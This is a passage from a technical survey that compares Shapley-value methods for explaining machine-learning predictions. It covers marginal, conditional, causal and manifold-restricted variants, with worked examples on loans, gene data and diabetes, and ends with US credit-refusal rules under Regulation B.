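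The conditional and causal values agree here because the only inference that matters for this model is from season to temperature, which is also the direction of causation. They can differ when a model predicts a cause from its effects. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), X affects M and M affects Y. A model predicts X from M and Y, but uses only M because Y adds nothing once M is known. The paper's value functions imply conditional values of 0.22 for M and 0.14 for Y. The causal values are 0.36 for M and 0 for Y, because changing Y would not change M.

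Heskes and colleagues also explained a boosted-tree model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared October 10 and December 3, 2012, two days with temperatures of about 13 °C, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals respectively. With marginal values, most of the credit went to temperature, and the explanations were nearly the same for both days. With causal values, season also received credit, and the explanations differed between the days. They prefer the causal explanation because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, but they acknowledge that this needs testing with users. An engineer who wanted to know which columns the model uses would still need the marginal values.

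### Putting causes first

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional value function but averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the bike example, the only such order is season then temperature. On the warm-season day, the season gets 400 and the temperature gets 100. On the cool-season day, the season gets −400 and the temperature gets 900. These values satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except symmetry.

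For a model of income based on US census data, Frye and colleagues used only the orders that put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex then had the largest conditional value of any feature, though its value was fairly small when they used all orders. This happened because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which add less once sex is known.

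The opposite order can help detect discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women got in, only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In a second simulation, unrecorded referrals also favoured men. They put department before gender, so gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Gender's value was close to zero in the first simulation but not in the second. The test depends on a judgement that choice of department is a fair reason for unequal admissions.

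Heskes and colleagues object that adding a causal link of zero strength can abruptly change asymmetric values. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features, x1 and x2, is "yes", and the features are independent and each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". When the output is 1, the marginal, conditional and causal values are all 0.25 for each feature. If a user declares that x1 comes before x2, the asymmetric values become 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, even though x1 has no effect on x2. An assumed order can matter even without correlation because the later feature gets all the credit for the interaction.

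In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, Mark van de Wiel and colleagues applied asymmetric values to data on 845 people with colorectal cancer. Their random forest used gene activity, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour location to predict how long patients would live without a relapse. They measured its accuracy by the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients that the model ranks in the correct order. The C-index was 0.754, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and leaving out the gene data lowered it only to 0.731.

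| Share of the C-index | All orders | Genes before tumour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and location | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The small drop of 0.023 thus understates how much information the genes carry about relapse, because tumour stage carries much of it too. But the further increase from 0.130 to 0.173 comes from the order the researchers chose, so it is not evidence that the genes affect the stage. Gene activity may also change as the tumour advances, which would make the assumed order partly wrong. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading the values as causal effects without further assumptions.

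### Crediting the links between features

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) argue that any method giving each feature a single number has to ignore or divide some of the effects. For example, causal values give the temperature less credit just because the season is also included as a feature. Shapley Flow instead credits the links in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects.

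Each link carries the value of one feature to the next. Until we switch a link on, the feature at its end still receives the value from a background case. The method switches links on one after another, following each path through to the prediction, and credits any change in the prediction to every link on that path. It then averages over the possible orders. Compared with an average day, the bike example has these credits:

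| Link | Warm-season day | Cool-season day |
|---|---|---|
| Season → temperature | 400 | −400 |
| Other influences → temperature | 100 | 900 |
| Temperature → prediction | 500 | 500 |

The first two rows are the asymmetric values, and the last contains the marginal value of the temperature. A reader can therefore see both what the model uses and where its input came from. The credit entering the temperature always equals the credit leaving it.

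Wang and colleagues also explained a survival model based on a US health survey of 9,932 people. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, age raised the predicted risk by 0.10 under the marginal method and 0.16 under the asymmetric one, but its conditional value was −0.26. The person's low blood magnesium suggested someone older than 40, so learning the actual age lowered the expected risk. The conditional value could mislead a reader into thinking that being older protected this person.

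### Whether conditional values confuse correlation with causation

Rozenfeld argues that such results show the conditional method to be "fundamentally unsound" and the marginal method to be preferable. For two features, the conditional value is the average of the value if x1 affects x2 and the value if x2 affects x1. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method treats a mere correlation as causation in both directions.

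In the loan example, the late payment adds 20 and the debt adds 10 in one order, and they add 0 and 30 in the other. Averaging over the two orders gives the conditional values of 10 and 20. Each order gives the asymmetric values for one causal direction, so in any model with two features, the conditional values are the average of the asymmetric values for the two directions.

The result depends on using asymmetric values. The table shows what happens with the causal values of Heskes and colleagues, which use both orders.

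| Why late payments and debts go together | Causal value: late payment | Causal value: debt | Asymmetric value: late payment | Asymmetric value: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments lead to debts | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Debts lead to late payments | 5 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| A shared cause, such as losing a job | 15 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Each leads to the other | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The first two causal rows average to 12.5 and 17.5, halfway between the marginal and conditional values. This holds for any model with two features, because each causal direction uses the conditional expectation for one feature and the marginal expectation for the other.

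Rozenfeld's argument is a good reason not to read conditional values as effects, but it is a weaker objection to reading them as information, because we can use either of two related features to predict the other. We can guess the temperature from the season or the season from the temperature, without either inference implying a cause. The orders in Shapley's formula can represent the orders in which someone might learn the facts.

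The argument also doesn't show that marginal values are a reliable guide to effects in the world. Heskes and colleagues proved that marginal values equal causal values if shared causes explain all the correlation, as in the third row of the table. But in the bike example, where the season affects the temperature, the season's marginal value is zero even though changing the season would change the predicted rentals. Rozenfeld's preference for marginal values is sound for questions about the model's inputs, where the causal links are known.

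### Good predictors that are not causes

An accurate model can use a feature that doesn't cause the outcome and doesn't predict it on its own. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a clinic that tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, although some patients have eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose, and 15 percent of patients have diabetes. A patient might have a glucose reading of 140 after eating 100 grams of carbohydrates, compared with an average of 60 grams. The patient's chance of having diabetes, calculated from the paper's equation for glucose, is as follows.

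| What we know | Chance of diabetes (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Carbohydrates | 15 |
| Glucose | 61 |
| Both | 2 |

The conditional values for an accurate model are about −30 for carbohydrates and 17 for glucose. The large breakfast lowers the estimate because it can explain the high reading without diabetes. This is collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become correlated once we know their common effect. A reader who took −30 as a causal effect would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

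Martin and Haufe propose a modified formula that observes the feature of interest but sets the others by intervention. Setting someone's glucose would reveal nothing about what caused it, so carbohydrates get zero. Glucose still gets 17 because it is a sign of diabetes, though not a cause. In a second simulated example, a high body mass index tended to get a negative conditional value for diabetes but a positive value under the new method.

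These values no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. The patient's estimate falls by 13 points, from 15 to 2, but the new values sum to 17. The new explanation omits the breakfast, which is needed to explain why this patient's estimate was so low. The method is therefore better suited to studying a disease than to explaining a prediction. Causal Shapley values also give carbohydrates a negative value, because they explain the model, and an accurate model's estimate does depend on breakfast.

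Collider bias could also affect the admissions test. Suppose unrecorded talent affects both the choice of department and admission. Among applicants to the same department, gender could then be associated with talent, and would get a nonzero value even if the university ignored gender.

The features that matter most for predicting an outcome can also differ from those that matter most for deciding whom a policy would help. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, used data from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th of 15 features for predicting how long someone would stay unemployed, but second for explaining differences in the estimated effect of the bonus. The exact ranking is uncertain because the estimated effect for a typical person varied widely when they repeated the analysis. But the two rankings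 measure different things, so they need not match even with perfect estimates.

### Where the causal knowledge comes from

The causal methods need knowledge that the data alone rarely provide. All four explanations in the loan table fit the same six borrowers, so collecting data on more borrowers of the same kind would not show which is right.

| Method | Causal knowledge required |
|---|---|
| Asymmetric values | Which features come before which, as far as known |
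| Causal Shapley values | The same, plus whether shared causes or mutual effects explain the remaining correlations |
| Shapley Flow | A complete causal graph of the features |
| cc-Shapley | A complete causal graph of the features and the outcome, with no unmeasured common causes |

Sometimes the causal order is obvious. Age comes before education, and in a recording of brain activity each moment comes before the next. An experiment can also settle the direction of an effect. Algorithms can infer causal graphs from data under certain assumptions, such as linear effects with non-Gaussian noise, which Martin and Haufe used in some simulations. Frye and colleagues note that the performance of such algorithms varies greatly, and they advise users to have an expert check any causal information, since a wrong order would cancel the benefits of their method.

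Published examples often rely on rough or known causal graphs. Wang and colleagues call the graph for their health survey an oversimplification meant only for illustration. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) includes a simulated benchmark that computes causal Shapley values directly from the causal model that generated the data. Tests like this can measure how well a method works when the graph is right, but not how much errors in the graph would distort the results.

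If several graphs are plausible, a user can calculate the values under each and report the range. In the loan example, the causal value of the late payment ranges from 5 to 20. A lender that could not rule out any of the four explanations would have no basis for telling the applicant which problem mattered more.

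## Whether one explanation can satisfy both demands

Knowing what causes what can change how much credit each feature gets, but it does not settle whether an explanation should follow the model or the data. An ideal method would do both, giving zero to every feature the model ignores and not depending on predictions for cases that never occur. No method can always do this if it gives each feature one number and those numbers satisfy efficiency.

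### A short proof of the conflict

In the earlier example, two features are always equal, both 0 in half of the cases and both 1 in the other half. The models f = x1 and g = x2 both output 1 at the input (1, 1). Each model's average output is 1/2, so efficiency requires its two attributions to add up to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

Any method that depends only on a model's outputs for cases that can occur must explain the two models in the same way, because they agree on all such cases. The model dummy axiom requires x2 to get zero under f and x1 to get zero under g. Because the explanations are identical, both features get zero under both models. The sum is then 0 instead of 1/2, which contradicts efficiency.

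Marginal values avoid the contradiction by depending on inputs that never occur, so x1 gets 1/2 under f and zero under g. Conditional values give each feature 1/4 under both models, which violates the model dummy axiom. Giving both features zero would satisfy both demands but would not explain the prediction.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give an informal argument close to this proof. They start with a model that ignores a feature and set its output to zero outside the data support, which can make the new model depend on that feature. The two models agree on every real case, so they argue that a zero attribution for the feature would be misleading. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, illustrate the problem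 with marginal values using a model that outputs 1 in a rectangle containing no data and 0 everywhere else. On every real case, this model agrees with one that always outputs 0, but its marginal values are not always zero.

The demands conflict exactly only when some combinations of feature values cannot occur. If every combination can occur, two models that agree on all possible cases agree everywhere, and marginal values meet all three demands. A similar problem remains when some combinations are possible but rare. If two standardized Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.99, the models x1 + x2 and 2 × x1 make nearly the same predictions for most cases. At (1, 1), both models give each feature a conditional value of about 1, as with exact copies, but the marginal values equal the coefficients, which are 1 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 0 for the second.

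Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that the conditional Shapley values of two models never differ by more than the models' predictions do, when both differences are measured by root mean square over real cases. Marginal values have no such limit under some kinds of dependence between features, so retraining a model can greatly change its marginal values while hardly changing its predictions.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related theorem about ranking two correlated features whose order of importance can reverse when someone retrains the model. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then reverse too, so one that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied. They checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

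Their remedy is to average the attributions over many retrained models, which produces ties between interchangeable features. Averaging the marginal values of f and g above gives each feature 1/4, the same as the conditional values. But this average describes a collection of models, and a rejected applicant may want to know about the one that the lender used. (One can also train a single model to spread its weight over correlated features.)

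### Discarding altered rows that could not be real

ManifoldShap, the method that Taufiq and colleagues propose, samples unknown features as the marginal method does, but then discards any altered row outside a chosen region Z. The region is usually an estimate of the data support. If we treat the features as separate inputs that do not affect one another, the value function is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) is in Z].

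In the loan example, no borrower has a debt in collections without a late payment, so the method discards the altered rows for D, E and F when only the debt is known. The other three rows give v = 60. When only the late payment is known, all six altered rows are possible and v = 40. The late payment gets 5 points and the debt gets 25. Unlike the marginal values, these values would not change if the model predicted 80 instead of 20 for the impossible combination.

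The method proposed by Taufiq and colleagues matches the conditional calculation for one coalition and the marginal calculation for the other. Its split of 5 and 25 lies outside the range between the marginal split of 15 and 15 and the conditional split of 10 and 20, although they call the method a compromise between marginal and conditional values.

ManifoldShap does not always satisfy the model dummy axiom. In the two-copy example, it discards every row in which the copies differ, so each copy gets 1/4 under both models. Taufiq and colleagues proved that the axiom still holds if the allowed range of each feature does not depend on the others. An unused feature then gets no credit, even if it is correlated with other features. They also proved that ManifoldShap uses the distribution closest to the interventional one among methods that average the model's output over some distribution and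 ignore everything outside Z.

One test of ManifoldShap used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that output x1. Across 500 cases, x2 had the larger attribution in 4 percent with ManifoldShap, over 30 percent with conditional values and none with marginal values. A second model added 5 × x2 to the output outside a region that held about 99.9 percent of the data. For this model, x2 had the larger attribution in over half of the cases with marginal values, but in only about 10 percent with ManifoldShap. ManifoldShap therefore stayed closer to the original model's marginal values than the second model's marginal values did. The test treats those original values as the truth, so it cannot show that conditional values are wrong.

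Another test used a classifier that relied only on race for realistic rows but switched to two made-up columns for unrealistic ones. On COMPAS data and on US crime data, the marginal method ranked a made-up column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked a made-up column first. However, the classifier switched at the edge of the same region that ManifoldShap used, and a developer who placed the switch elsewhere might have hidden more of the bias.

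The choice of the region Z can matter as much as the choice of method. In the earlier hospital example, 5 percent of patients had mild disease and received treatment, and another 5 percent had severe disease and did not. If Z includes all four combinations, ManifoldShap gives the marginal values for a treated patient with severe disease, −5 for treatment and 35 for severity. If Z excludes the two rare combinations, each feature gets 15. Treatment then appears to raise the predicted risk, even though the model predicts a lower risk for treated patients at either level of severity. ManifoldShap also cannot explain cases outside Z, which may include real people with unusual records.

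### Weighting predictions by how common the inputs are

Instead of drawing a boundary, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply each prediction by the density of its input. Their joint baseline value function is

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) × p(x_S, b_rest),

where b is a fixed baseline case and p measures how common a combination is. A strange prediction for an impossible input has no effect because its p is zero. A second version averages over many baselines.

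Yeh and colleagues proved that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms about f and p together. These axioms tie the attributions less closely to the model. The dummy axiom, for example, applies only to features that affect neither the prediction nor the density. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the difference in f × p, not in f, between the explained input and the baseline.

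For the loan applicant, with a baseline of no late payment and no debt, the calculation is as follows.

| Known features | Prediction | Share of borrowers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Late payment | 30 | 1/6 | 5 |
| Debt in collections | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 60 | 1/3 | 20 |

The late payment gets 10 and the debt gets 5, for a total of 15, although the applicant's prediction is 50 points above the baseline's. Even if the model predicted 10 percent for everyone, the debt would get −1.7, because the products would still vary with the shares. Taufiq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which f is e^(x1²/2) and the two features are independent and follow bell curves. The density of x1 exactly cancels the effect of x1 on the model's output, so x1 gets zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

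The joint baseline method resists manipulation. Yeh and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then altered it to respond to sex in the opposite way on unrealistic inputs. The two networks made the same prediction for over 99 percent of test cases. The importance assigned to sex fell sharply under the fixed-baseline and marginal methods, by more than half under two conditional estimators, and only slightly under the joint baseline method. For one of the conditional estimators, however, they altered the surrogate that estimated v, so that result shows a weakness of the estimator, not of exact conditional values.

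Their test on images suggests that this robustness comes with a weaker explanation of the model's prediction than the fixed baseline gives. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions first and scored how quickly the model's output fell, with lower scores being better. The fixed-baseline method scored 0.504, the joint baseline method 0.549 and the conditional method 0.556. When they measured the fall in f × p instead, the joint baseline method scored best, at 0.207, compared with 0.270 for the fixed baseline. The joint baseline method's practical advantage is that density is fairly quick to estimate. Training a classifier to tell real inputs from altered ones took 74 seconds, compared with about 50 minutes for the conditional surrogate.

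### Using known rules between columns

Sometimes explicit rules make certain combinations of feature values impossible. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) considers tables built from databases in which some columns determine others. In its loan example, age determines a "life stage" column. To explain the rejection of a 35-year-old, Kernel SHAP ran the model on 35-year-olds whose life stage was "older". It ranked life stage first, with an attribution of 0.23. RelShap, which allows only combinations that satisfy the rules, ranked age first and gave life stage an attribution of zero.

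Its value function is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) satisfies the rules].

RelShap uses the ManifoldShap formula but defines the region by rules instead of estimating it. If the lender's rule is that nobody has a debt in collections without a late payment, RelShap also gives 5 and 25 for the loan applicant. With no rules, it returns marginal values. When a known column determines another column's value, the software fills in that value instead of discarding the row. It searches for rules in the database's structure, in the query that built the table and in the data, and lets the user check them.

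Lee and colleagues tested RelShap on a model that used only age for valid rows. For rows with impossible combinations of feature values, the model added an arbitrary amount that depended on life stage. Kernel SHAP produced impossible combinations for 31.8 percent of coalitions, ManifoldShap for 5.1 percent, an estimated conditional method for 4.8 percent and RelShap for none. RelShap always ranked age first, while the other methods sometimes ranked life stage first.

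Exact conditional values would also have avoided impossible combinations. With only these two columns, RelShap's formula gives the exact conditional values, because the ages that fit a life stage are the ages of the people at that stage. The test therefore shows the benefit of knowing a rule instead of estimating it, not an advantage over the conditional definition. RelShap gives up the model dummy axiom for the same reason ManifoldShap does. If x1 and x2 determine each other, both get credit even if the model uses only one.

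Rules found in small datasets can be false. If every borrower in a table has a different income, income appears to determine every other column, so knowing it would fix the whole row. Exact matching fails in the same way with continuous features. RelShap also does nothing about combinations that are rare but break no rule, such as treatment for mild disease. On nine datasets, it often changed which features ranked highest, but the real data have no known correct answers, so we can't tell from those changes whether its rankings are better.

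### Explaining correlated features as one unit

The proof of the conflict assumes that each column must get its own number. If we treat the two copies as one unit, the unit gets 1/2 under both f and g. Neither model ignores the unit, so all three demands hold.

Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that the marginal and conditional methods give each group of features the same value if every group is treated as a single unit and the groups are independent. Every coalition then consists of whole groups, so the known features carry no information about the unknown ones. Adding up the values of individual features within each group does not always make the two methods agree.

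For example, suppose a different lender's model predicts a 10 percent chance of default and adds 40 percentage points for borrowers who have a debt in collections and want a large loan. Late payments and debts occur together as they do among the original six borrowers. Half of all borrowers want a large loan, regardless of their record. An applicant with a late payment, a debt and a request for a large loan has a predicted risk of 50 percent, which is 33.3 points above the average.

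| Method | Late payment | Debt | Late payment and debt together | Loan size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, separate features | 0 | 20 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Conditional, separate features | 4.4 | 14.4 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
| Either method, record as one unit | – | – | 20 | 13.3 |

The conditional sum of 18.9 differs from the group value of 20 because the borrower's record and the loan size interact in the model. The marginal sum matches here because the model does not use late payments, but it would not always match if the model used both features in the group. Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that the sum equals the group value under either method if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group.

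Grouping also makes marginal explanations stable when the groups are independent. The marginal values of the groups then equal the conditional ones, so a small change in predictions for real cases can change the group values only slightly. If the groups are dependent, the two methods can again give different values, and the guarantee no longer applies to marginal values. Swapping whole groups still avoids impossible combinations within each group.

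Miroshnikov and colleagues find the groups from the data by clustering features by the maximal information coefficient, which measures dependence between two features and can detect curved relationships as well as linear ones. In a simulation with seven features, this clustering recovered the three true groups, one of which contained a number and noisy versions of its square, sine and half. Ordinary correlation detected only one of the links. But the maximal information coefficient also compares features only in pairs, so it can miss cases where two features together determine a third that is unrelated to either one alone. The user must also choose how much dependence to tolerate between groups.

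A group value does not show which of the group's features the model uses, so an auditor who groups sex with marital status cannot tell from it whether the model responds to sex. The Owen value, an extension of Shapley's rule, divides a group's total among its members by averaging only over orders in which the members of each group stay together. In the example above, the marginal version gives 0 to the late payment and 20 to the debt, while the conditional version gives 5 and 15. Both versions total 20, so they disagree only about how to divide it within the group.

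### Reporting two numbers for each feature

Another way around the proof is to give each feature two numbers. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, split each added contribution in the conditional calculation into a model part and a dependence part:

- **Model part:** E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | x_S] − E[f(X) | x_S]
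- **Dependence part:** E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | x_S, x_i] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | x_S]

Feature i's conditional Shapley value can be split into a model part and a dependence part. The model part is the effect of entering the feature's value into the model, and the dependence part is the effect of that value on the distribution of the features still unknown. Each part is averaged over all orders in which the features can become known, and the two averages add up to the conditional value. This split has the same form as the direct and indirect effects of Heskes and colleagues, but needs no causal graph.

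The model part always satisfies the model dummy axiom, and the total depends only on real cases. The table shows how the loan applicant's values change when we alter the prediction for a debt without a late payment.

| Prediction for the impossible combination | Feature | Model part | Dependence part | Conditional total | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Late payment | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
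| 20 | Debt | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 80 | Late payment | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 80 | Debt | 25 | −5 | 20 | 30 |

The totals stay the same, but the model part for debt rises from 10 to 25. The model part therefore still depends on predictions for people who do not exist. It also differs from the marginal value, and the model parts alone do not satisfy efficiency, because in the first two rows they add up to 15, not 30.

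In a linear model with two standardized Gaussian features and coefficients b1 and b2, the model part of feature 1 is b1 x1 − (r/2) b1 x2, and its dependence part is (r/2) b2 x1. In the exchange described earlier, the model part is what feature 1 keeps of its own effect, and the dependence part is what it receives from feature 2. The model part thus measures the effect of feature 1's value relative partly to its overall average and partly to the value expected given feature 2.

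Michiels and colleagues tested this interpretation with a linear model of Boston house prices. They took features that lowered a town's predicted price and reset them to average values. Marginal values identified the most useful changes when the features were reset to their overall averages, and model parts did so when they were reset to their averages given the unchanged features. The researchers acknowledge that both results follow from the formulas for linear models.

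They use two imagined cases to argue that people need both numbers. A court's model predicts reoffending from a person's record and ignores race, while a hospital's model predicts heart attacks from heart rate and ignores obesity. In both cases, each feature is "yes" for half of the people, and the two features agree 70 percent of the time. When both are "yes", the used feature has a model part of 0.4 and a dependence part of 0, while the ignored feature has a model part of 0 and a dependence part of 0.1. From these numbers, the defendant can see that the model does not use race, and the patient can see that obesity is related to the prediction.

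Michiels and colleagues also suggest that the patient could lower the predicted risk by losing weight. The 0.1 does not support this advice, because it measures an association and would be the same even if weight had no effect on heart rate. They agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but use associations because causal knowledge is often unavailable. Their method requires estimates of the conditional distributions, and errors in those estimates can affect both parts.

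A simpler option is to report the marginal and conditional values side by side. In the original loan example, the difference between them shows that the correlation moves 5 points from the late payment to the debt.

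## Whether the choice should depend on the use: loans, genes and fraud review

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are right in general, and that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. In their view, marginal values are suited to understanding a particular model, and conditional values to using a model to study the world. They were responding partly to Kumar and colleagues, who saw the conflict between the two value functions as a serious problem for Shapley explanations.

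Statisticians had discussed a similar question about linear regression, according to *Shapley Explanations*, an online chapter that sorts explanation methods by the questions they answer. In 1980, Lindeman and colleagues proposed dividing the variance that a regression explains by averaging each feature's contribution over all orders of the features. Their method can credit a feature that the regression does not use, and in 2005 Feldman proposed an alternative that gives such features no credit. Grömping noted in 2007 that whether crediting unused features matters depends on why someone wants to measure importance.

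Chen, Janizek and colleagues supported their position with two experiments, one on loans and one on genes. Each favoured a different method.

### Lowering an applicant's predicted risk

The loan experiment used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds of default, on features such as age, number of open bank accounts and amount requested. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set up to ten of the highest-ranked ones to their averages, one at a time. They considered an explanation better if the predicted log-odds of default fell faster. The log-odds fell much further with marginal rankings than with conditional ones.

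This result was guaranteed, because in a linear model, resetting a feature to its average lowers the output by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. The total fall after any number of resets is the sum of the reset features' marginal values, so resetting the features with the largest values first lowers the output at least as much as any other order.

The earlier linear model with coefficients 2 and 0 and a correlation of 0.8 shows how badly a conditional ranking can do on this test. At the input (1, 2.5), the conditional values are 0 and 2. An applicant who followed them would reset the second feature first, and the prediction would stay at 2. The marginal ranking puts the first feature first, and resetting it lowers the prediction to 0. The experiment shows that the difference is large in real loan data, but it scores explanations by the same quantity that marginal values measure,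 as the experiments of Janzing and colleagues did.

The guarantee fails when features interact. In the original loan example, the applicant has a predicted risk of 60 percent, and the table shows what would happen if one of the two entries changed to "no".

| | Late payment | Debt in collections |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the prediction if only this entry changes | 40 | 30 |
| Marginal value | 15 | 15 |
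| Conditional value | 10 | 20 |
| Fixed-baseline value (neither problem) | 30 | 20 |

The debt and the late payment have equal marginal values, and the conditional values rank the debt higher, although removing the late payment would lower the prediction more. Only the fixed-baseline values rank the two changes correctly. An applicant who wants to compare single changes would do better to ask the lender to run the model on each altered record.

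The test also ignores whether an applicant can make the changes. An applicant can't change their age, and changing some features also changes others. *Shapley Explanations* contrasts two questions a loan applicant might ask, "What if I say my income is X?" and "What if I increase my income to X?" Suppose a lender's risk score falls by 3 points for every $10,000 of income and by 1 point for every $1,000 of savings. An applicant earns $20,000 less than average, so income has a marginal value of 6. Typing the average income into the form would lower the score by 6 points. If the applicant actually earned the extra $20,000 and saved a tenth of it, the score would fall by 8 points after a year, with 2 of those points coming from the added savings.

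Conditional values would not give the 8 points either, because they reflect the correlation between income and savings across all borrowers. Answering the second question requires a causal method, or at least an estimate of how much this applicant would save.

### Finding genes that affect the response to a drug

In the gene experiment, the model was only a means of learning about biology. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random as causes and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those genes and some random noise, so they could check how many of the 40 each method found.

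They fitted a Lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their conditional attributions, then by that of their marginal ones. Down to every position in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the true causes than the marginal ranking. Both did better than a random order.

This is probably because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Suppose gene A affects the response and gene B does not, but their correlation is 0.95. Both are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the model gives a coefficient of 1 to whichever gene it keeps. The average sizes of the attributions are as follows.

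| Gene the Lasso keeps | Method | Gene A (a cause) | Gene B (not a cause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Marginal | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | Conditional | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| A | Marginal | 0.80 | 0 |
| A | Conditional | 0.45 | 0.38 |

If the Lasso keeps the wrong gene, B, the marginal ranking misses A, while the conditional ranking puts A close behind B. If the Lasso keeps the right gene, the marginal ranking is perfect, and the conditional ranking adds a gene that a laboratory would gain nothing by testing. In the leukaemia data, the conditional ranking helped more than it hurt. That could change with weaker noise or more data, because the Lasso would then keep the right gene more often.

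Chen, Janizek and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the explanation. They used an Elastic Net, a linear regression that penalizes the squares of the coefficients as well as their sizes. Two coefficients of 0.5 have the same total size as one coefficient of 1, but their squares add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The Elastic Net therefore tends to share weight between correlated genes, and its marginal Shapley values then share the credit too.

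Marginal values for the Elastic Net recovered more true causes than marginal values for the Lasso. The researchers describe the Elastic Net approach as about as effective as using conditional values for the Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours on a 2018 laptop. The experiment therefore supports spreading credit among correlated genes, but not conditional values in particular. Conditional values still have an advantage when the model is already fixed, since an auditor can't replace a lender's model with an Elastic Net.

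Neither approach can separate causes from genes that are merely correlated with them. In the simulation, only the 40 genes and random noise affected the response, but in real patients an unmeasured factor might affect both a gene's activity and the response. The gene would then rank highly without being a cause. For this reason, Watson recommends causal values for discovery.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. The two methods would then agree, and changing one factor would not create unrealistic inputs. But a factor that combines dozens of genes might be hard to interpret, and a borrower who was refused a loan would still need to know which entries in the application mattered.

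### Reasons that US lenders give for refusals

The loan experiment assumes that applicants want to know what to change. US law entitles refused applicants only to the main reasons for the decision, under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes official comments on the regulation.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors that the system scored, and the lender must include every factor that was a main reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The comment also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

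These rules conflict with some conditional explanations. Suppose a model uses income but not home ownership, and the two are correlated. Home ownership could have one of the largest conditional values, but the lender could not give it as a reason, because the model never scored it. Marginal values avoid this problem.

The comments describe two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark. A lender may also use another method if it gives substantially similar results. The comments do not mention Shapley values.

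For a scorecard that adds up points, the shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed. The made-up applicant below scored 30 points against a pass mark of 54.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 28 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Income | 15 | 22 | 7 | 27 | 12 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
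| Total | 30 | 60 | 30 | 55 | 25 |

The first set of shortfalls uses all applicants as background data, and the second uses those who just passed. Both are acceptable, but the main reason is payment history in one and income in the other. The comments therefore favour marginal values for simple scorecards, but let the lender choose between backgrounds that can give different reasons. They are less helpful for models with interactions, where a factor has no fixed number of points to compare with an average. A lender who used marginal values for such a model would have to argue that the results were similar enough.

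There is now less official guidance on this point. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices that the agency withdrew in May 2025, one of which dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. It does not list the comments on refusal reasons, and National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) does not include them among the core changes to Regulation B that the CFPB published in April 2026.

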